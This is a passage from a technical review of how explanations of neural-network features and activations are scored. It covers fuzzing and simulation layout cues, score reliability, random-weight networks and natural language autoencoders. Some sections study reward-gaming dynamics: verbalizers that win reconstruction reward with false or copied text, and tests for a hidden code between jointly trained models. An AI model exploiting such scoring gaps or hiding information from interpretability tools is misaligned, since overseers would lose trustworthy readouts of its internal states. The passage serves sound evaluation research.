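where $n$ is the number of tokens in a window and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the middle activations divided by their mean. Neuronpedia's runs have 20 activating passages and five silent ones. For the invented "stop" feature, with "stop" in the middle of all 20, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the rule scores 0.89. A simulator that perfectly follows the narrow description, "'stop' after 'don't'", scores only 0.77 on the same passages.

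The marks in fuzzing provide a second cue. In an activating passage, Neuronpedia's software marks the tokens that reach at least 30% of the peak. In a silent passage, it marks as many tokens as the feature activates on average, including faint activations. Silent passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating passages. The software also resets its random number generator each time, so the marks are in the same positions in every silent passage.

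The third cue is the order of the passages. OpenAI's simulation data lists each neuron's five strongest passages first, so predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives a positive correlation. This prediction did better than GPT-4's simulator on 287 of 400 neurons.

| Test data | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, fuzzing | Yes if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
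| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, fuzzing | Yes unless the passage has the silent passages' number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, fuzzing | Yes unless the passage has the silent passages' number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, fuzzing | Yes unless the 25th token has a mark | 0.978 | not measured |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL, simulation | Active throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

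(The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies and the simulation scores are correlations.)

Chen also derives the highest score that any rule based only on the marks can reach:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1+\text{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance between the marks on activating passages and those on silent ones. It is the largest difference between the two groups in the share of "yes" answers to any yes-or-no question about the marks. In Delphi's default setting, all the silent passages have a mark on the 25th token, but only 4.3% of the activating ones do. That difference of 0.957 gives a score of $(1+0.957)/2\approx 0.978$. If the marks have the same distribution in both groups, TV is zero and every such rule scores 0.5.

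Detection is safer because its passages have no marks. SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, also centres its windows on the peak, but the peak's position doesn't help a scorer that only classifies whether a passage activates the feature. Chen found a different flaw in Delphi that also affects detection. Delphi had already shown the explainer ten of the 50 test examples for each feature, which favours descriptions that fit those particular examples.

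### Did the scorers use the cues?

Whoever wrote the rules knew how the data had been made. A language model scoring a few passages at a time doesn't have that information, and GPT-4 wasn't shown the order of OpenAI's files. The results show that a scorer can get a high score without the explanation, but not that any scorer did.

The 0.979 is also somewhat uncertain. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version was used. If the marks on silent passages were in random positions instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models' 0.838. This wouldn't affect the rule based on the number of marks, which doesn't use their positions.

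The three scorers don't seem to have relied on whether the middle token was marked. The best direct evidence comes from passages where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, though there were only 16 of these for each scorer. Each scorer accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages with no mark in the middle and rejected all five silent passages that had one. The scorers may have used the number of marks, since their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the counting rule also did well.

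To see whether the cues change which features look best, Chen built a cleaner test set for 49 of the features, using 64-token windows from ordinary web text with the peak in a random position. (Activations recomputed without the marker that normally starts a text had a median correlation of only 0.082 with Neuronpedia's values on its own passages.) Jev's simulation scores ranked the features similarly on the stored and clean passages, with a Spearman correlation of 0.732. The scores on the stored passages had a weaker correlation, 0.512, with the middle-token rule's scores.

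There is no sign that the cues reordered the features, but the test might have missed a moderate effect. When Chen tried the test on artificial rankings that mixed real scores with the effect of layout, it detected a problem only when layout had a weight of at least 0.6.

On the clean windows, Jev averaged 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled among the features. The best rule that predicts the same position for every feature scored 0.015. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Most of Jev's score came from finding the right tokens within passages, which requires knowing more than a passage's topic. Explanations can therefore carry real information about activations, even if a score on the stored passages is poor evidence that they do.

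A scorer trained on the stored passages is more likely to pick up the cues. Chen trained a small model with explanations of 360 features to predict which tokens were active. It scored 0.526 on 100 new features, while the same kind of model trained without explanations scored 0.438. On the clean windows, the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193. It may have learned something about which words tend to activate features in general, but it learned little from the explanations. Anyone who trains a simulator, as Choi and colleagues did, should also train one without explanations for comparison.

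Scores can be unreliable even when the test passages are clean. Most of the 49 features had two published explanations, and Chen used Jev's scores to choose the better one. When the test passages for each feature were split into two halves, the highest-scoring explanation differed between the halves for 25% to 31% of the features. Random choices would have differed about half the time.

### The same feature, scored again

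Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when researchers repeat the process with a different but equally reasonable setup. They used Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland, with roughly 250 features per experiment. They scored explanations on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, the FADE measure that drops when a feature activates strongly on text without the described concept.

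They varied one thing at a time. They tested text from the Pile (a mixed collection that the SAEs were trained on), C4 (general web text), Wikipedia and computer code. To vary the sample, they drew ten passages at random from a feature's 100 strongest, repeated this five times, and wrote and scored a new description each time. They also compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, scored three paraphrases of each description, and compared three SAE designs.

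Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance comes from lasting differences between features, and the second from changes in the same feature's score. An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. By the usual convention, anything below 0.5 is poor and 0.75 or more is good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no detectable consistency. Each cell below gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus:

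| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly change when a description is paraphrased, so they seem to respond to its meaning. However, every metric becomes unreliable when a new set of passages is drawn. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Checking that an explainer keeps writing the same description is therefore no substitute for scoring the description again.

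Some of this noise is expected from such small tests. If a scorer applies the narrow "stop" description perfectly to ten activating passages and ten random ones, it should average 0.80 on detection. The score depends on how many of the ten activating passages contain "don't", and it falls between 0.70 and 0.90 in about nine draws out of ten. A test this small can easily rank two descriptions in the wrong order when their true scores differ by 0.05.

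Small samples can't explain all of the difference between draws. On Pythia, the average simulation score over all features was 0.522 in one draw and −0.124 in another. With about 240 features, chance differences between individual features should move the average by only about 0.02, so something that affected all features must have changed between draws. The simulation prompt's instruction to give one number per text may have contributed. A shift shared by all features lowers the ICC without changing their order, but the order was also unstable. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as two random sets would.

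Low reliability across text collections is easier to explain, because a feature may be clear in prose but rarely activate in computer code. That explanation works less well for the Pile and C4, which are both mostly general English text. On average, fewer than one feature ranked in the top ten by simulation score on both.

### Why the pipeline outweighs the SAE

Van der Ben and colleagues also divided the variation in scores among the five things they varied. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 50%, the text for 38%, the explainer for 5%, the wording for 4% and the SAE design for 2%. Design had its largest share, 15%, in detection on Apertus, where the text accounted for 46%. That was the only case in which design mattered more than any one of the pipeline choices.

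Comparing the combined effect of four pipeline choices with the effect of a single design choice exaggerates the result. The small share for design may also mean that these three SAEs, trained for the same layer of the same model, are about equally easy to explain. A much better design could have a larger effect, but the results are still a good reason not to compare scores from papers that used different text or samples. Which design appeared best also depended on the metric. The largest difference on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, between Matryoshka and standard SAEs on simulation, and the same two were nearly equal on fuzzing.

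Van der Ben and colleagues judged fuzzing unreliable under every condition, while Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed with human ratings better than any other score, with a correlation of 0.69. Random noise limits how strongly a score can correlate with an independent measure, so a correlation of 0.69 requires a reliability of at least $0.69^2\approx 0.48$, unless both measures share the same noise. The reliability figures for fuzzing in the table are all 0.35 or lower.

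The results probably conflict because the fuzzing test used in 2026 barely worked. Its average score on Pythia was between 0.53 and 0.57, depending on the text, and guessing gives 0.5. If nearly all features score close to chance, there are few lasting differences between them, so the ICC has to be low. Paulo and colleagues had median fuzzing scores of about 0.75 and used many more passages per feature. Their result is better evidence of what fuzzing can do when it works, although they didn't test whether a new draw would give similar scores. The 2026 result shows that an implementation can produce fuzzing scores with almost no information in them.

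### Features of a network that has learned nothing

A score can also be stable and correct without measuring what researchers want to measure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A network with random weights can't predict text, so its features can't represent anything it has learned.

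They used three kinds of random network. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens at the input and output. As a control, they also fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if the token had appeared before.

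In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped at every layer tested, while the control stayed near chance. The difference between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer network from a random one.

Features in random networks probably score well because random layers scramble a token's vector in much the same way each time. An SAE can then find a direction for a particular word, and such a feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how evenly each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained networks but stayed low in random ones, where most features responded to one token or a few. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens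 and also had high-scoring descriptions.

Here are five of their features. The three random ones are from the network that kept its trained embeddings.

| Network | Active on | Description, shortened | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | "record" | The token "record" | 0.969 |
| Random | "contents" | Nouns for information or materials contained in something | 0.932 |
| Random | "-unted", as in "vaunted" | The token "ol" | 0.926 |
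| Trained | Names such as "Dunham" and "Jolie" | Parts of personal names, especially surnames | 0.900 |
| Control | No clear pattern | Various common words and parts of speech | 0.497 |

The score for "record" is correct because the description is right about when the feature is active, which is all fuzzing tests. But a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues are careful not to claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained networks.

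The other two random features cast more doubt on the score. The description for "contents" is much too broad, and the one for "-unted" is wrong, but both scored above 0.92. Fuzzing is known to be lenient towards broad descriptions. The wrong description may have scored high because the scorer saw several passages together, some with the same word ending marked and others with unrelated words marked, and could separate them without using the description. This is only a guess from one example, but if it is right, the cue was in the text rather than the layout.

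### Features that hide several meanings

Average scores can also hide the features that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* ranks features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on an input. In the typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features account for 7.8% of the total activation, and in some SAEs over 30%. An ordinary average gives each of them the same weight as any of the thousands of features that rarely fire.

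The study, published in October 2026, tests descriptions differently. A language model reads a description and three passages, one each with low, medium and high activation, and has to rank the passages by activation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The difference was statistically significant for five of seven SAE designs.

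The 2.3-point gap is small, and it could also arise if the strength of dominant features were harder to predict. Better evidence that these features mix several meanings comes from 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts. The most dominant features in these SAEs were less likely to be active within a single concept, which could be judged without a language model. The results support checking dominant features separately, but the paper calls them "systematically less interpretable", which seems stronger than the results for real models justify.

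The study's criticism of yes-or-no tests is only partly fair. Its example is a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. A random sample would probably contain neither, so a description that mentions only Socrates would look perfect. But detection deliberately includes passages that activate the feature, so it would catch the omission if the sample included mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles.

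Yes-or-no tests miss differences in strength. For 80 artificial features, the researchers compared the correct description with one that swapped the medium and high activations. Their ordering test scored the correct description higher for all 80, and a test that predicts activation in steps, like simulation, did so for 67. Tests in the style of detection and fuzzing did so for 22 at most, because both descriptions cover the same inputs. If the "stop" feature reaches 10 after "don't" and 2 after "won't", a description with those strengths reversed gets the same detection score as the correct one.

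Good descriptions of two features can also fail to show that the features do the same thing. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active together only seven times in the sample, but amplifying either one raised the probability of the same next token and had nearly the same effect on the output. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls this feature sharding. This is only one example, but researchers can look for similar cases without amplifying the features, by comparing their decoder directions and where they are active. On average, 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions were active in largely separate places.

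### Controls for a score

The simplest control is to shuffle the explanations among features. If a description still scores high when assigned to the wrong feature, the score must come from something other than its fit to the feature, as it may have for the "ol" description. Jev passed this test on detection with Neuronpedia's passages, where shuffling lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.803 to 0.504. But this control doesn't detect vague descriptions. The broad "stop" description would pass, scoring 0.995 against random negatives for its own feature and about 0.5 for an unrelated one. Swapping descriptions between similar features would be a stricter test. In McCann's data, 101 features shared the label "plural nouns", so swapping descriptions among them would leave every score unchanged.

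Chen recommends publishing the scorer's result alongside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation. The rules need to be chosen in advance, since someone who tries enough of them on a few passages will find one that works by luck. On the clean windows, using the true activations to choose the best position separately for each feature gives a correlation of 0.171. The smaller Llama model's 0.194 was not clearly better, although it was far above the same model's score with shuffled explanations.

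In fuzzing, giving each silent passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating passage of the same length can remove the layout cues. The marks then follow the same pattern in both groups, so no rule based on them alone can be expected to beat 0.5. Chen derived this fix but did not test it. The fix wouldn't stop a scorer from detecting that the same word is marked in several passages. Showing the scorer one passage at a time would prevent that but would require more calls.

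A network with random weights is the right comparison for claims about what a model has learned, but not for judging whether a description is good, because a description of a feature in a random network can be perfectly accurate.

Repeated draws show whether a score would hold up. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest rescoring the same features on several draws and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance. Averaging the draws also makes the score more reliable. If one draw has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ draws has

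$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Detection on Pythia, at 0.18 for a single draw, would need five draws to reach 0.5 and 14 to reach 0.75. On Apertus, it would need 14 to reach 0.5. The estimates for simulation and purity were at or below zero, so by the formula no number of draws would be enough, and the test itself would have to change.

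## Rebuilding the activation from the text: reconstruction scoring

A description of a single activation can't be tested on new passages, so reconstruction scoring rebuilds the activation from the description and compares the result with the original. Anthropic writes, "We consider an explanation to be good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction." Researchers train natural language autoencoders (NLAs) directly on this score, so any weakness in it also affects what an NLA learns to write.

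### From a vector to text and back

An NLA has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to write four or five snippets of text describing a vector, which replaces one token's embedding in the prompt. The verbalizer isn't given the passage that produced the vector. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to and including the one the vector came from. It takes the finished text as input, and a learned matrix and offset convert its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original vector.

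The verbalizer and reconstructor train badly if both start as unmodified copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave them a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next, ending with the role of the final token. They then trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the lists. Claude saw only the texts, so the lists are guesses about what a model might be representing.

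Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes a text $z$ about an activation $h$, the reconstructor returns its guess $\hat h(z)$, and the verbalizer's reward is

$$r(h,z)=-\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor trains on the same texts by ordinary regression. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start model helps keep the text readable, which the reward alone doesn't require. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even though reconstruction improved.

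The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation and all activations are scaled to length 1. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. A higher FVE doesn't mean better explanations when the models differ. Of the three Claude models tested, Opus 4.6 had the NLA with the lowest FVE, but its explanations did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information that the activation should encode.

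Chalnev had independently described a similar method two months earlier in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), and warned that successfully reconstructing an activation from its description does not imply that the description is good.

### Why vagueness costs more than falsehood

The reconstructor's best guess is the average of all the activations that could have led to the text. "The model is processing text" fits every activation, so the best guess is the overall mean and the FVE is 0. The FVE can be lower if the reconstructor has to return a vector of length 1, since the mean is shorter than that. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, are not scored this way. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes their answers as often too vague to be falsified.

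An invented example shows how false descriptions score. Suppose a model reads four kinds of text equally often, and each kind always produces its own activation: $(2,1)$ for bread recipes, $(2,-1)$ for soup recipes, $(-2,1)$ for contracts and $(-2,-1)$ for patents. The mean is $(0,0)$ and the variance is 5. For simplicity, the vectors keep their original length. The table gives the FVE for five ways of describing these activations, using one reconstructor that was trained on the descriptions and another that takes them literally.

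| Texts | Trained on these texts | Takes them literally |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: "a bread recipe" | 1 | 1 |
| Vague: "a recipe" or "a legal text" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Vacuous: "a text" | 0 | 0 |
| Right subject, but the kind of recipe or legal text is a random guess | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Always false: "a patent" for bread, "a contract" for soup, and the reverse | 1 | −3 |

The false texts get a perfect score from the trained reconstructor because each one still corresponds to a single activation. The reconstructor learns that "a patent" means bread. Adding random details doesn't lower the score compared with leaving them out, because the reconstructor learns to ignore them. Only the literal reader penalizes false texts. A real reconstructor is somewhere between the two, because it starts from a model already trained on English but adapts to whatever the verbalizer writes.

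The vague texts score 0.8 because the subject accounts for four fifths of the variance. FVE penalizes missing information by how much that information changes the vector, which may have little to do with how much it matters to a reader. A plan or a suspicion could be important but account for a tiny share of the variance.

For the NLA for Gemma 3 12B, a good reconstruction score depends largely on identifying the final token, the one the model has just read. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that nearly all of this NLA's explanations have three paragraphs, on the type of document, the surrounding context and the final token. Removing the first two paragraphs raised the reconstruction error only a little, but removing the last one raised it much more.

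### Looking for a hidden code

Joint training could lead the verbalizer and reconstructor to develop a code hidden in word choice or order, as it could with an explainer and a simulator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. Condensing them to a few sentences or removing contradictory claims lowered FVE substantially, but those changes also remove information.

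Denamganaï found little evidence of the expected private dialect in an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. When a language model from outside the pair reworded an explanation, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it would have with an explanation of another activation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. In 5% of cases, however, rewording moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in the text indicated which cases.

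These results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. They don't rule out a code made of false statements, because a faithful paraphrase or translation would preserve them. In the invented example, "a patent" would still stand for bread after translation into French.

### How many of the claims are true

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that could be checked against that text. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, the most reliable type, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about specific details such as alleged quotations. Many false claims were related to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a well-known chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

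The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose as reconstruction improved in the open models it studied. These findings cover only claims about the input. Nobody can check claims about what the model intends in the same way, and they could be more or less accurate.

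In principle, the reconstructor could help find false claims, since a claim that doesn't reflect the activation should contribute little to rebuilding it. Deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. But both patterns were too noisy to use for judging individual claims. Claims that also appeared in the explanations of nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

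False details can also support the reconstruction. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a small forum study of one 27-billion-parameter model, found that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's explanations had no support in the input. Replacing these specifics with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while replacing the topics and styles lowered it by 0.072. This is compatible with the deletion results, because deleting a claim only removes information, whereas changing a name can point the reconstructor towards the wrong vector. The reconstructor may therefore rely most on the details that people should trust least. Anthropic advises reading NLA explanations for their themes instead of their individual claims.

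The same forum study added a reward term for names and numbers in the explanation that also occur in the input. Over 800 more training steps, the share of matching names and numbers rose from 12% to 42%, and FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. At least in this model, false details were not necessary for the reconstruction quality it had reached. The term only checks for exact matches, so a verbalizer could still earn the reward by copying a name from the input into a false claim.

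### Steering with an edited explanation

A causal test asks whether an explanation's content has anything to do with what the model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation that had suggested the rhyme "rabbit" for the carrot couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two vectors, and added it to the model's activation at the end of the first line:

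$$h\;\to\;h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering. At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

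The steering might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited text contained it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a single token and steered with the difference, which produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. They take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. But the setup was fragile, and the behaviour didn't seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

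*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes a weaker reading, in which the difference vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt with that content. The state would then affect the choice but would not have to be a belief. This reading seems safer, partly because the invented phrase about a white jacket was in both versions of the rabbit explanation, so the subtraction should cancel most of its effect. Successful steering therefore supports the edited claims and provides almost no evidence about the rest of the text.

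### Starting an NLA from false statements

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much reconstruction depends on the text being true by changing what Claude wrote for the warm start. They used Qwen2.5-7B and, for comparison, trained a normal NLA, which reached an FVE of 0.70.

The sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was first added to every one of Claude's texts. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. The penalty for empty text explains the removal, because a sentence that is the same for every activation does not help the reconstruction and uses up part of a limited text.

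Next, they asked Claude for false statements related to each passage. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After supervised training, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.33 on the false texts, compared with 0.61 on the normal ones. Reinforcement learning then closed nearly all of the gap.

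| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 judged claims from 1,000 samples, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the passage. The NLA that started from false statements ended with 99.3% of its claims implausible, yet its reconstructions were almost as good as the normal NLA's. Training also made the normal NLA less truthful, so its rate of 7.6% isn't good evidence for the usual method either.

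The researchers offer two hypotheses. One is that a few true details are enough. Even when Claude was making everything else up, it nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and an NLA warm-started on only the paragraph about the final token reached 0.67. The other is that the false statements vary with the passage in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn what each kind of falsehood indicates, as it does with "a patent" in the invented example.

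Both could be true, but the first has more direct evidence. It also suggests that 99.3% overstates how false the texts were. A claim that quotes the right final word but wrongly predicts what follows may count as almost entirely false, even though the quoted word could be most of what the reconstructor needs. The experiment used one fairly small model and little training data, and the normal NLA was much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6. Even so, the experiment shows that FVE alone can't distinguish a mostly false NLA from a somewhat more truthful one.

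A high FVE doesn't require a description. In a quick follow-up, the warm start trained the verbalizer to reproduce the last 64 tokens of the passage. It mostly invented text in a similar style instead, but after reinforcement learning it also reached 0.67. Given the *real* 64 tokens, the reconstructor scored 0.81 before any reinforcement learning, higher than with any of the explanations. Copying the input is therefore an effective way to raise the score, but it adds nothing for a reader who already has the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation in their NLAs but say that it doesn't dominate. Their explanations are also too short to contain the full contexts they trained on.

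### Telling activations apart without telling true from false

A text can be wrong in its details and still show which activation it came from. In one of Chalnev's examples, the passage was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. Yet when Chalnev turned descriptions back into vectors, the closest of 1,000 activations was the right one 95.7% of the time. Reconstruction therefore tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation faithfully. The argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* rests on this distinction.

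Denamganaï measured the two separately on one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test has to decide which of several texts best fits an activation $h$, and it scores each text $c$ by the cosine of the angle between its reconstruction and the activation:

$$\text{score}(c;h)=\cos\big(\hat h(c),\,h\big)$$

This score favours the NLA because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer, and because the score uses the real activation, which a person reading the explanation would not see.

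One test compared the NLA's explanation for each of 40 conversations with explanations of activations from eight other conversations. The NLA's explanation scored higher in all 320 comparisons. A second test compared it with copies in which a language model had changed a single claim and almost none of the wording. A separate judge confirmed that the meaning had changed. Over 35 conversations, the original scored higher only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points, 95% interval 47% to 73%), which is compatible with guessing.

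In one conversation, the rival had "copyright" in place of "trademark" and kept the other eight claims. On average, changing one claim in this way moved the reconstruction 0.06 degrees further from the activation. Light paraphrases that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees further, and an explanation of a different activation moved it 23.86 degrees further. The score therefore penalizes light paraphrases more than a changed claim, although a reader would accept the paraphrase and object to "copyright".

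The geometry explains why the change is so small. The reconstruction is already about 22 degrees from the true activation, and changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at a right angle to the existing error. For a movement $\delta$ at exactly a right angle to an error $\theta$, the new error $\theta'$ satisfies

$$\cos\theta'=\cos\theta\,\cos\delta$$

With $\theta=22°$ and $\delta=1.6°$, $\theta'$ is about $22.06°$. Most of the movement is sideways, so the score barely depends on whether the new word is true.

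True claims may still score slightly better than false ones. When Denamganaï swapped single words without deliberately making a claim false, the original beat the altered version between 48% and 51% of the time across six methods, slightly less often than it beat the false alternatives.

The test's main weakness is that it treats the verbalizer's own text as true. In the false-start experiment, 92% of the claims from a normally trained NLA for the same model were implausible. If the released NLA is similar, many comparisons were between two false claims, and the 60.2% figure may understate how well the reconstructor would recognize a true one. The rival claims also concern only the conversation's content, which anyone could check by reading it. How well the score separates true from false claims about the model's intentions remains untested.

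### Information that leaves the mean unchanged

Even a perfect reconstructor would fail to reward some true information. Lek and colleagues show this for activations and guesses of length 1, as in the released NLAs. For an activation $h$ and a guess $u$, the squared error is

$$\|h-u\|^2=\|h\|^2+\|u\|^2-2\,u\cdot h=2-2\,u\cdot h$$

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the activations that are still possible after reading the text. The expected error is $2-2\,u\cdot\mu$. It is lowest when $u$ points in the same direction as $\mu$, which gives

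$$\min_{\|u\|=1}\mathbb{E}\,\|h-u\|^2=2-2\,\|\mu\|$$

The best possible error depends only on the length of the mean. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The "horizontal" text below is Lek and colleagues' example, and the "right or up" text is added for comparison.

| Text | Directions left | Informativeness | Length of the mean | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
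| No information | All four | 0 bits | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | 1 bit | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | 1 bit | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | 2 bits | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out half of the possibilities, so they are equally informative in Denamganaï's sense. But "horizontal" scores zero because right and left cancel out. Something similar could happen in a language model if "this statement is true" and "this statement is false" were opposite directions. The explanation "the model has classified the statement as true or false" would be informative, and possibly important, but wouldn't improve the reconstruction unless it said which. Real activations are unlikely to cancel so exactly, but even partial cancellation would make some true information count for less than it should.

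Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and rewards the text for helping to remove the noise. Suppose the activation's true direction is "right", and noise has moved it to a point about equally close to "right" and "up". The text "horizontal" then rules out "up". Over all noise levels, the ideal reward for "horizontal" is about $\log 2$ nats higher than for an uninformative text, which matches the one bit of information "horizontal" provides. In tests on three open models, Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful as those of ordinary NLAs and contained fewer unsupported claims. The reward still doesn't depend on any comparison between the text and the source, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can favour unsupported wording.

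## Checking the claims and their help with a task

In claim checking, a judge compares each statement in an explanation with the source, which is everything the model had processed up to that point. Neither NLA reward includes this comparison. In task scoring, a reader answers a question using the explanation but not the source, and the tester grades the answer.

### Comparing each claim with the source

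Lek and colleagues have a language model sort every claim into one of four groups: supported by the source, contradicted by it, unsupported, or not assessed. The judge has to quote its evidence for the first two verdicts. The main score, assertion risk, is the share of assessed claims that fail:

$$\text{assertion risk}=\frac{\text{contradicted}+\text{unsupported}}{\text{supported}+\text{contradicted}+\text{unsupported}}$$

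They also measure how many of the explanation's tokens are in failed claims, so longer failed claims count more.

Other studies use different rules. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, the study that started an NLA from false statements, told the judge to skip any claim it couldn't decide and to give partial credit generously. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also leave out uncheckable claims. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims, and the source supports two, contradicts three and has no bearing on the other five. Its assertion risk is 80%, so 20% of its claims pass, but a judge that skips the five undecidable claims would score it as 40% accurate. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies examine the same NLA.

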